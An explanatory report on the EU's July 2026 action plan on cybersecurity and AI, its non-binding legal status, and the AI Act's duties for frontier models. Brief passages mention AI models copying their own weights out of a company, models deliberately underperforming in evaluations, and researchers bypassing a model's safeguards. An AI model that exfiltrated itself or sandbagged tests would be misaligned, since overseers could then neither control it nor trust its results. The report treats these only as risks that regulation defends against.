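# How the July 2026 EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI fits existing EU law

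## The July 2026 action plan and the laws it builds on

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the European Union's policy response to AI models that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The Commission, the EU's executive, presented it in Strasbourg on 7 July 2026 as COM(2026) 577. The plan is a Communication, a document that sets out Commission policy but is not itself legally binding. It contains nine key actions under three pillars and proposes no new legislation. Any legal force behind those actions comes from laws the EU had already adopted, chiefly the AI Act, the NIS2 Directive, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the Cyber Resilience Act and the Cyber Solidarity Act.

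### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

All software contains mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets an attacker do something the software's makers never intended, such as read other people's data, crash a machine or take control of it. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that an attacker uses to do this. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The maker writes and releases the patch, but it protects only machines where someone has installed it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had no days to fix it.

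Ideally, a researcher finds a flaw and tells the maker privately, the maker issues a patch, and users install it before any attacker has built an exploit. But once the patch is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was. Turning that knowledge into a working exploit used to be slow and require scarce expertise, which gave defenders more time to install the patch.

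On average, organisations no longer have time to patch a vulnerability before attackers exploit it. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions, set out the figures in an April 2026 blog post, *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Google's annual M-Trends report put the mean time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation at 63 days in 2018. The latest estimate is minus seven days, so attackers typically strike before a patch exists. Large organisations usually need 30 to 60 days to install a patch, because they have to test it, introduce it in stages and prepare in case it breaks something.

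Google's average time to exploitation covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and the data predate the models that prompted the action plan, so those models did not shorten it. CERT-EU makes the narrower point that AI lets far less capable groups work at something like the pace of states, which have run large vulnerability research programmes for years. For example, FunkSec, a criminal group of apparently limited skill, briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware operation with tools that AI had largely written.

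The number of vulnerabilities is a separate problem. One company told ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that it had registered about 80 vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026 (ENISA, 2026). When it began to use the newest AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. This is one unnamed company's experience, but the same difficulty applies generally, because finding flaws now takes much less effort. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders still have to check each finding, write a fix that does not introduce a new flaw, and get it installed.

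### Mythos and the export controls

The announcement of a single AI model prompted the Commission to start work. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. CERT-EU describes a test on the Firefox browser in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two.

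Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public but shared it for defensive use with a group of large American companies and organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and with some 40 others that maintain important software. The restriction kept the model from criminals but also from most European defenders. After learning that Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use every day, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several Member States demanded access, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Anthropic offered ENISA access at the end of May, but the agency began testing a Mythos model only about three months later, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

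By then access had become a foreign policy issue. On 9 June Anthropic released two new versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to withhold both from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

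Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so the fullest public explanation is Anthropic's own. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and argues that weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, while Mythos 5 returned at first only to a set of American organisations.

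The Commission presented its plan a week after the controls ended, but the dates do not support reading it as a reply to them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, had already promised a list of actions on 19 May, in a debate in which several of the largest groups in the European Parliament called for a dedicated strategy. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026) records that many of the speakers already worried about dependence on American models. The controls added urgency, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) observed, and were a concrete example of the risk. In the plan, the European Commission warns of reliance on "frontier AI systems made elsewhere that others can suddenly switch off", and promises contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign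 government switches them off.

### The three pillars

The Commission uses "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced models available or under development. The first pillar covers the safety of these models and their use by European defenders. Under it, the Commission plans an EU capacity for evaluating models, guidance on access to restricted ones, and a platform where organisations can try out AI in cyber defence. The second pillar aims to prepare critical sectors, smaller companies and open-source projects for AI-assisted attacks, largely through advice from ENISA and faster patching. Under the third, the EU would pay for European AI security tools, train people to use them, and work towards its own frontier models.

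The evaluation work in the first pillar relies on the AI Act, while the second pillar relies mostly on the other four laws. The third pillar concerns money, computing power and skills, and would need little from any of these laws.

### The five laws

| Law | Whom it binds | What it protects | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Providers of AI models and systems, and organisations that use AI systems in their work | Health, safety and fundamental rights, including against large-scale harm from the most capable models | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement of those duties since 2 August 2026; other parts on other dates |
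| NIS2 Directive, (EU) 2022/2555 | Member States and, through national law, organisations in 18 critical sectors | The networks and information systems behind services such as energy, transport and health | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
| DORA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 | Banks, insurers and other financial entities; their critical technology suppliers come under EU oversight | The financial sector's ability to withstand and recover from IT failures and attacks | 17 January 2025 |
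| Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 | Makers, importers and distributors of hardware and software | Users of those products, through secure design and the handling of vulnerabilities after sale | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; full application on 11 December 2027 |
| Cyber Solidarity Act, Regulation (EU) 2025/38 | Chiefly EU bodies and Member States | Europe's shared capacity to prepare for, detect and respond to large-scale incidents | In force since 4 February 2025 |

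Four of the five laws are regulations, although most are called "Acts". A regulation applies directly in every Member State from the date it sets, so software makers in Lisbon and Riga can read their duties in the same text. A directive requires Member States to achieve a result through national laws, a step called transposition. NIS2 is the only directive, so a power company or hospital gets its NIS2 duties from a national statute. If a parliament is late in passing that statute, the company or hospital may have no NIS2 duties that an authority can enforce.

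Member States had until 18 October 2024 to transpose NIS2, according to the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies*. More than twenty months later, in the action plan, the Commission was still calling on them to transpose and implement the rules urgently.

The AI Act treats AI models and AI systems differently. An AI model is a trained program that takes an input, such as a stretch of code, and produces an output, such as a list of suspected flaws. An AI system is a product that combines one or more models with an interface and other software. Fable 5 is a model, and Claude.ai, the chat service through which people can use it, is a system.

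Duties for systems depend mainly on their purpose. A system used as a safety component in an electricity grid counts as high-risk, while a writing aid built on the same model usually does not. Duties for models fall on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and place them on the EU market. These models can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. Heavier duties apply if a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Help with cyberattacks is one such risk, so the plan relies on the Act's rules for models.

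### The strain on the laws and the Commission's claim

The EU adopted all five laws between December 2022 and December 2024, before any publicly known model could do what Mythos does. They remain relevant now that attackers are faster, but an organisation can comply with them and still be too slow.

Patching is the clearest example. NIS2 and DORA require organisations to manage the risks to their systems, which includes patching promptly. But in many companies a board has to approve each change to a live system, while an automated attack may leave only a few minutes to respond. ENISA calls this mismatch an "Authority Gap". Software that installs patches without waiting for approval would close the gap, but it could break a system that a hospital or power grid depends on. A company that patches on a careful monthly cycle may satisfy its auditor and still be open to attack for most of the month.

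More vulnerabilities and incidents mean more notifications, which also strains the authorities that receive them. ENISA concedes that it, manufacturers and national response teams may need more capacity to handle a large increase. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that companies may struggle to investigate and report so many flaws within the deadlines of the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules were written before discovery sped up.

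In mid-2026, ENISA expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to roughly match the frontier models of the time within 9 to 12 months, or by around the middle of 2027. Manufacturers do not have to comply fully with the Cyber Resilience Act until December 2027, and products already in use will take far longer to replace. Restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, offers no protection against a model that people have already downloaded.

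The European Commission writes in the plan that the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and DORA form a solid framework that, "if implemented effectively, is robust to technological and threat developments". It treats the Cyber Solidarity Act as an operational complement to these four laws. The Commission's press release of the same day, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), omits the condition about implementation and calls the framework "fit to address cybersecurity" in an age of AI.

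The condition matters because the EU had not met it in July 2026. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models were almost four weeks away, the Cyber Resilience Act would not fully apply for another seventeen months, and the transposition of NIS2 was unfinished. The claim was therefore a forecast that could not yet be tested against experience. It could prove wrong if Member States, companies and the Commission lack the staff, money or political will to carry out the laws. It could also prove wrong even if they meet every duty, because the duties might be too slow or leave something out, and then only new legislation would help.

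In the May debate Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the Left group, told the Parliament that European legislation was not sufficient for the risks these models pose. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, judged that the Commission had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access. Virkkunen told the Parliament that current law already supplied the framework and the tools, and that the Commission would consider more if necessary. But Agence Europe reported that her examples of current law included the revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the law that governs ENISA. The Commission had proposed that revision in January 2026, together with amendments to NIS2, and the Parliament and the Member States had yet to agree on it.

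## Whether the plan creates new legal obligations

The action plan places no new legal obligations on companies, AI providers or Member States. Two law firms told their clients the same. Van Bael & Bellis (2026), in *Commission presents Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the plan as building on existing law "rather than introducing new legislative obligations". Matheson (2026), in *EU Commission publishes Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan*, agrees but adds that many of the actions will directly affect organisations in the EU. Both points are right, because EU courts and authorities sometimes give weight to non-binding documents.

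### What a Communication can do

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the legal acts that the EU's institutions can adopt. Regulations, directives and decisions are binding, while recommendations and opinions "shall have no binding force" (European Union, 2012). Communications are not on the list. The Commission uses them to explain its policy, to announce what it will do with powers and money it already has, and to ask others to act. To impose a new duty on, say, software makers, it has to propose a law to the Parliament and the Council or use a power that an existing law gives it.

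However, a document's name does not settle its legal force. In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), a Belgian labour court asked the Court of Justice what effect it should give to Commission recommendations on occupational diseases. The Court answered that judges must look at a measure's content to see whether the institution that adopted it intended it to bind. A true recommendation creates no rights that a person can enforce in a national court. But national courts must still take it into consideration when they decide a case, particularly where it helps to interpret national rules that implement it or where it supplements binding EU law.

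The plan's content, like its name, suggests that it creates no new legal obligations. The Commission writes that its planned guidance on access to restricted models will not introduce new obligations for providers. If criminals stole a patient's data from a hospital, the patient could not sue the hospital simply for ignoring the plan's advice on patching. It is less clear whether a judge in such a case would have to consider the plan, because *Grimaldi* concerned formal recommendations and the plan is a Communication. A lawyer could argue that the reasoning in *Grimaldi* covers any official text that supplements binding EU rules.

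### When guidance binds the Commission, and when it does not bind others

The Commission can bind itself by publishing guidance. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), about a cartel of companies that made district heating pipes. The companies objected that the Commission had calculated their fines under guidelines introduced after the infringements. They lost on that point because they could have foreseen that fines might rise. But the Court also held that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct aimed at outsiders and announces that it will apply them. If it then departs from those rules, a court may find that it has breached general principles of law, such as equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations. The guidelines only settled how the Commission would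 use its power to impose fines, and the legal basis for the fines was still the regulation that gave it that power.

The action plan contains few rules of this kind. It is mostly a list of projects, and a company could hardly go to court because a testing platform opened late. Documents that the Commission writes under the plan could contain such rules. For example, the Commission intends to propose criteria for the external evaluators that test AI models under the Code of Practice, the voluntary code that providers can use to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. If the Commission announces that it will judge evaluators by those criteria, it may find it hard to reject one that meets them.

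National authorities, which supervise most of the organisations that must comply with NIS2, have more freedom. The Court's December 2012 ruling in *Expedia* suggests that Commission guidance does not bind them. The French competition authority had objected to an agreement between the travel company Expedia and the French railway SNCF to sell train tickets online. Expedia replied that the companies' market shares were below the thresholds in a Commission notice on minor agreements. According to JD Supra's summary of the judgment, the notice bound only the Commission. Morais Leitão adds that national authorities may take the thresholds into account but do not have to.

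Advocate General Juliane Kokott, the Court's adviser in the case, would have given the notice somewhat more weight. She thought national authorities should consider it and give reasons for departing from it. Sanchez-Graells (2012) discussed her opinion in *This is not (well, yes) binding, but (maybe) you can disregard it*. *Expedia* is a competition case, but its reasoning probably applies more strongly to the action plan, because the notice contained precise thresholds for deciding cases and the plan has none.

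### "Must", "should" and "will"

The Treaty imposes duties with the word "shall", as EU laws generally do. In the plan, the Commission uses "must", "should" and "will", but not "shall". None of the three words it uses reliably indicates whether a legal duty exists.

In the plan, "must" often applies to Member States. The European Commission uses it when calling on them to transpose NIS2, which the directive already requires. According to Matheson, the Commission announced on 8 July, the day after it presented the plan, that it had referred Ireland and other countries to the Court of Justice for failing to transpose the directive. It could have done so without the plan, because the directive had set a deadline. The Commission also writes that Member States "must consider the risks from advanced AI in their supervisory work", but it cites no article of any law for this. An authority would not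 break the law merely by disregarding that sentence.

The plan usually uses "should" when it addresses companies. It says that financial entities and operators in critical sectors should prepare for more frequent attacks, install patches faster, and start using AI tools that are already available, including open-source models, to find flaws in their own systems. These are recommendations, although NIS2 and DORA may already require some of the same steps. In one place, "should" refers to an existing duty, where the Commission asks Member States to update their national policies on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (the agreed procedure for reporting a flaw before publishing it) "as part of their obligations under the NIS2 Directive".

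The Commission mostly uses "will" for its own work and for ENISA's. Some of these promises are firm, such as the one to launch a funding call for an EU capacity to evaluate AI models. Others are cautious, such as those saying the Commission "will explore" buying access to frontier models jointly with Member States and "will aim to" open European supercomputers to cyber defenders. The promise with the most legal weight is that the Commission will exercise its supervisory and enforcement powers under the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Those powers come from the Act and would exist without the plan.

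### The nine key actions

| Key action | Deadline | Responsible | Kind of instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. EU evaluation capacity for AI models, including for cybersecurity | 2027 | Commission | Infrastructure, through a funding call |
| 2. Blueprint for structured access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities | Last quarter of 2026 | Commission, in coordination with ENISA | Guidance |
| 3. Secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence | Last quarter of 2026 | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | Infrastructure |
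| 4. Advice on protection against AI-powered threats and on using AI securely in cyber defence | From the third quarter of 2026 | ENISA, with other EU bodies | Guidance |
| 5. Better practices and tools for managing vulnerabilities | From the third quarter of 2026 | Commission, Member States, ENISA and industry | Coordination |
| 6. Pilot campaign to make critical open-source software more secure | Last quarter of 2026 | ENISA, with the Commission, Member States, open-source communities, other EU bodies and industry | Voluntary scheme |
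| 7. Grand Challenge on AI-assisted vulnerability remediation | Last quarter of 2026 | Commission, with the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre and ENISA | Funding |
| 8. Access to the computing power of AI Factories for cyber defence | None | Commission and Member States | Infrastructure |
| 9. Training modules on AI for cybersecurity professionals | Last quarter of 2026 | Commission, Member States and industry | Coordination |

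None of the nine items is a proposal for a regulation or directive. Five are due in the last quarter of 2026, less than six months after the Commission presented the plan. Matheson thought some of the timelines might be ambitious given the investment required.

Joining one of these projects is voluntary, but people and organisations that join can take on obligations. Users of the testing platform will have to follow shared rules on security and confidentiality, and a company that wins EU funding normally signs a grant agreement with conditions.

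### How guidance can still affect a legal decision

Guidance matters most where a law sets a general standard and leaves the details open. NIS2, for example, requires organisations in critical sectors to take security measures appropriate to their risks, but it sets no general deadline for installing patches. In each case, a national supervisor usually decides first whether the organisation patched quickly enough, and a court decides if the organisation appeals.

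Suppose ENISA advises hospitals to patch internet-connected systems within a week if attackers are likely to exploit a flaw. A hospital waits six weeks, and criminals get in through that flaw. The supervisor could not penalise the hospital just for ignoring ENISA's advice. It would have to show that the hospital's measures were not appropriate under the national law that transposes NIS2. But it could use the advice as evidence that the danger was foreseeable and that experts thought a faster response was feasible. The hospital might answer that an untested patch could have stopped its medical equipment, and that it had disconnected the vulnerable machines from the internet in the meantime. That could be a good defence, but it would fail if ENISA's advice were a binding rule with no exceptions.

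The legal effect of ENISA's advice depends on how specific it is. Advice to patch promptly would add almost nothing to the law, while a suggested number of days for fixing a particular kind of flaw would give supervisors a benchmark. The effect will probably also vary between countries. If the reasoning in *Expedia* applies, one supervisor could use the advice as its normal standard while another gave it little weight, and a company operating in both countries would have to satisfy both.

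### Money, computing time and skills

The largest sum under the third pillar is €200 million for research and development on AI-based cybersecurity and the security of AI. The funding comes from two existing programmes, Horizon Europe for research and Digital Europe for putting technology into use, and runs until the EU's current long-term budget ends in 2027. The European Commission describes these as investments "already being made", so the plan did not create a new €200 million fund. The plan mentions three Horizon Europe projects, due to start at the end of 2026, on AI that monitors systems, detects attacks and repairs the damage.

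The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC), an EU body that manages cybersecurity funding, was already distributing this kind of money before the plan. In March 2026 it opened a Horizon Europe call worth up to €56.2 million, with topics including tools for developing more secure software and hardware (ECCC, *New ECCC call for proposals under the Horizon Europe Programme*, 2026). A separate Digital Europe call is worth up to €96 million, including €15 million for AI-based tools to help public authorities, security teams and organisations under NIS2 detect threats and find vulnerabilities (CADE, *EU cybersecurity centre opens €96 million funding call*). The Commission does not list the calls that make up its €200 million, so it is hard to tell how much these two contribute.

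The other figure, €100 million, is for investment in strategic defence technology by the European Innovation Council Fund, through which the EU buys stakes in young technology companies. Only part of it will go to cybersecurity and AI companies, and the Commission does not say how much.

These sums are very small compared with the cost of European frontier models. The Commission estimates that the investment needed is hundreds of billions of euros and accepts that public money can cover only part of it. Even if all €300 million went to frontier models, it would be 0.3% of €100 billion. In June 2026 the Commission began consulting Member States and the European Investment Bank Group on a new body that would take large stakes in strategic technologies and attract private investors alongside it. The proposal was still at the consultation stage when the Commission presented the plan, which added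 no money to it.

#### The Grand Challenge

The Grand Challenge is the most specific new project in the third pillar. AI now finds flaws faster than it helps people repair them, which the European Commission regards as a structural advantage for attackers. The challenge would bring together AI and security companies, researchers, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source developers to build an AI system that helps security teams at every stage of remediation, from analysing a flaw and deciding how urgent it is to producing and installing a fix. Participants would test promising systems in realistic conditions before organisations across Europe could use them.

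The plan gives no budget for the challenge and no rules for choosing winners. No launch notice was readily visible by early December 2026, although the Commission's deadline was the end of that month. A launch would only start the work, so security teams are unlikely to have a finished tool from it for some time.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is a different project with a similar name. The Commission has already awarded it to a consortium called EUROPA, which is to use time on European supercomputers to build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages. That project is mainly about general AI capability, not repairing software.

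#### AI Factories and training

AI Factories are centres, supported by the EU and its Member States, that give researchers and companies access to supercomputers, data and technical help. Under the eighth key action, organisations could use them to test, train and run AI models for cyber defence. Nobody outside Europe could switch off a model running on these European machines if its users hold a copy. In practice, such models would mostly be open-weight. A company such as Anthropic would have to agree before anyone could install a restricted model like Mythos at an AI Factory.

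This is also the most tentative of the nine actions. It has no deadline, and the Commission says only that it will "aim to make available" this access. The plan does not specify how much computing time defenders would get or who would have priority when a machine is at capacity.

For skills, the Commission relies on its Cybersecurity Skills Academy, which coordinates training pledges from companies, training providers and universities. The Commission wants new modules on using AI tools by the end of 2026. ENISA will also add AI skills to its standard descriptions of cybersecurity jobs. Employers can decide whether to send their staff, as with the rest of the academy's work.

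### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The third pillar also relies on a law that does not yet exist. The European Commission proposed this regulation, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), COM(2026) 502, on 3 June 2026, five weeks before the action plan. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that the proposal addresses two connected problems, the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on cloud and AI providers from outside Europe.

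In the plan, the Commission expects the proposed law to prioritise frontier AI projects and allocate the EU's own computing resources to them, on top of what Member States provide. The Commission takes its definition of frontier AI from Article 2(4) of the proposal, so the category does not yet carry legal duties, unlike the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The proposal has moved forward since July but was still not law on 18 November 2026, when the European Parliamentary Research Service listed it as legislation in progress. A week earlier, Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported that the Parliament had presented a report on it. Members of the Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European companies compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud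 and AI infrastructure* (2026). The Parliament and the Council can still change the text, and both must agree on the final version.

Several European organisations support the proposal, while other organisations, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory and worry about losing access to the European cloud market. If negotiations weaken or delay the law, the Commission can still offer computing time at existing AI Factories, but it would lack the new legal framework it wants for giving frontier projects priority. The plan does not describe an alternative.

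### The dispute over whether the plan does enough

The Commission argues that Europe already has most of the rules it needs and should use them. In a statement quoted by Matheson, Henna Virkkunen said, "We must harness and focus existing capabilities, networks and the legal framework." *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) reports that she told the Parliament that NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act needed full implementation "now".

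Speed is the best reason to agree with her. The EU adopted NIS2 in December 2022, and more than three and a half years later Ireland had still not transposed it. A new directive on AI-assisted attacks could easily take as long, and would then come well after the powerful open-weight models that ENISA expects by mid-2027. A regulation would not need transposition, but it would still have to be negotiated, as the Cloud and AI Development Act is now. Supervisors can use existing laws much sooner.

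Critics doubt that the plan amounts to a strategy. Bertuzzi, writing for Euronews, calls it "a patchwork of existing regulatory tools and new initiatives" and reports that unnamed critics see in it a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork. "Patchwork" is a fair description, since the plan combines five laws, existing budgets and several new projects. But only two of the nine key actions consist of guidance, and the evaluation capacity and the testing platform would be useful additions if the Commission and ENISA build them well.

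The criticism is more convincing when applied to the companies that most need to change. The Commission wants them to patch much faster, but it can only recommend this where existing law does not already require it. A lack of time does not fully justify the absence of proposals either. The Commission could enforce current law while proposing narrow amendments where that law falls short, as it did in January 2026 for NIS2 and the law that governs ENISA.

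Some members of the Parliament worried more about Europe's lack of technology than about its laws. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right European People's Party, said in the July debate that Europe's dependence was not mainly about AI models. "It is about the infrastructure they rely on," she said, and she added that Europe had strong research but too few companies at the frontier. If she is right, the plan's success depends heavily on its third pillar, where the Commission has the least money relative to the task and is still waiting for a law.

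According to Roccia, members from across the political spectrum largely supported the plan and broadly agreed that Europe needs more digital sovereignty, including through public procurement that creates demand for European products. They seemed divided over whether this requires deregulation or stricter enforcement of existing rules. The plan fits stricter enforcement much better because it has no binding rules of its own. If the EU loosened the duties in NIS2 or the AI Act, the Commission's requests to companies would have less legal backing.

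## What the AI Act requires of the most capable general-purpose models

The binding rules for companies that develop models such as Mythos are in Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models pose systemic risk. Articles 53 and 54 set basic duties for providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that help providers show compliance. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

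### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises whenever a developer surpasses those models, rather than staying at a fixed level of danger.

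The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. It uses this threshold because computation is easier to measure than capabilities.

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model has high-impact capabilities or the provider knows that it will. The two weeks can start long before release. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, according to which providers should know in advance that they will cross the threshold because they have to allocate computing power before training.

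A provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A company might show that its training run went badly and that the model scores far below the leading models on every relevant test. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, it rejects the argument and the heavier duties apply.

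The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria include test results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date.

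### The basic duties

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model for the authorities, including how it was trained and tested, and to tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Those from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes.

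Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. None of the basic duties makes a model harder to misuse. Their main value for cybersecurity is that the AI Office can demand the documentation when it has doubts about a model.

### The four heavier duties and the two meanings of cybersecurity

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

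These duties cover both the risk that people use the model for cyberattacks and the risk that they attack its developer, for instance to steal the model.

In practice, the duties to evaluate the model and mitigate its risks require the provider to protect hospitals, banks and everyone else from users who would attack them with the model. The European Commission writes in the action plan that systemic risks include misuse of AI "in the cyber domain", although Article 55 does not mention hacking.

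The duty of cybersecurity protection covers theft of the model. Recital 115 lists leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and the circumvention of safety measures among the dangers, and suggests securing the model's weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

A company with excellent server security could still sell a chatbot that writes ransomware for anyone who asks. Even if the chatbot refused every such request, a thief who copied its weights could retrain it to comply. The more a provider relies on restricting access to a dangerous model, the more it needs to prevent theft.

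If a provider publishes a model's weights, theft is no longer a risk, but the provider still has a duty to mitigate misuse. This is much harder because the provider no longer controls who runs the model or how.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is tolerable. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this. It requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to examine four risks: cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of human control over the model; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

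Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. It includes making such attacks much easier for malicious actors, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits. A signatory cannot skip this risk because it designed its model for office work.

| Duty in Article 55 | What signatories do under the Code | What this means for cyber offence |
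|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test it rigorously, normally with external evaluators as well as their own staff | Measure how well the model finds flaws and builds exploits |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Set levels of risk in advance, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and add safeguards if it is not | Block or restrict help with attacks |
| Report serious incidents | Send the AI Office a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report cyberattacks that involve the model |
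| Protect the model and its infrastructure | Decide which attackers to defend against and secure the model accordingly | Stop thieves from copying a model that can write exploits |

Signatories have to protect against theft by criminal or other non-state groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They also have to protect against insiders, including AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company.

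Signatories have to consider any attackers they expect, beyond those the Code names. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, but a company whose model finds zero-days in every major operating system should probably expect a state to want to steal it. The Code does not require companies to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one people can already download.

### A model that crosses an internal threshold

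Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the legal threshold. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of settling the plan. It must then have an approved safety framework within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before release. The framework sets out how the company judges and controls risk.

The company's framework has three tiers for cyber offence. In tier 1, the model helps a skilled person find flaws. In tier 2, it turns flaws in widely used software into working exploits without human help. In tier 3, it carries out an entire attack on a well-defended network. The company's existing model is in tier 1. In the framework, the company must already outline the safeguards that tier 2 would require and estimate when its models will reach that tier, so that staff do not have to invent a response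 just before a launch.

Tiers have to be measurable, so the company chooses 40 recent vulnerabilities, sets up isolated copies of the affected software, and decides that a model reaches tier 2 if it exploits at least 10 of the vulnerabilities on its own. The new model exploits 14, so it reaches tier 2.

To get a reliable score, the company has to make a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability. Its testers need at least the skill and tools of real attackers, and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. They also have to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. External evaluators run tests too. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

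Even a score of nine might not have kept the model in tier 1, because signatories must allow a safety margin for weak testing and later improvements. An attacker with better tools might have got the tenth exploit.

Reaching tier 2 does not automatically rule out a release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an example of an "unacceptable" tier in its template *Safety and Security Framework*. The tier covers models that can carry out certain cyberattacks autonomously, and METR defines it as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

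The company therefore trains the model to refuse requests for exploits, filters its inputs and outputs, and gives only vetted security teams access to its full abilities. Testers then try to break these protections. If they quickly get round the filter, the company has to strengthen it, restrict the release further or delay it. If the protections hold, the company repeats the risk assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

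The company explains the decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must justify the conclusion and describe what would undermine it. The report also includes the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from external evaluators. The company normally submits it by the day of release. The Office can accept the full version up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. The Code does not require the company to wait for approval.

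If someone publishes a reliable way to bypass the model's safeguards after release, the company must reassess the risk and update the report, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Before adding tools that would make the model materially better at attacks, the company must complete a new assessment. Even without such events, it generally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months.

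The company would find it much harder to justify publishing this model's weights. Users could then run it without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing, and the company could not recall the copies. Under the Code, safeguards must withstand this kind of retraining, and whether they are adequate depends on how the provider releases the model.

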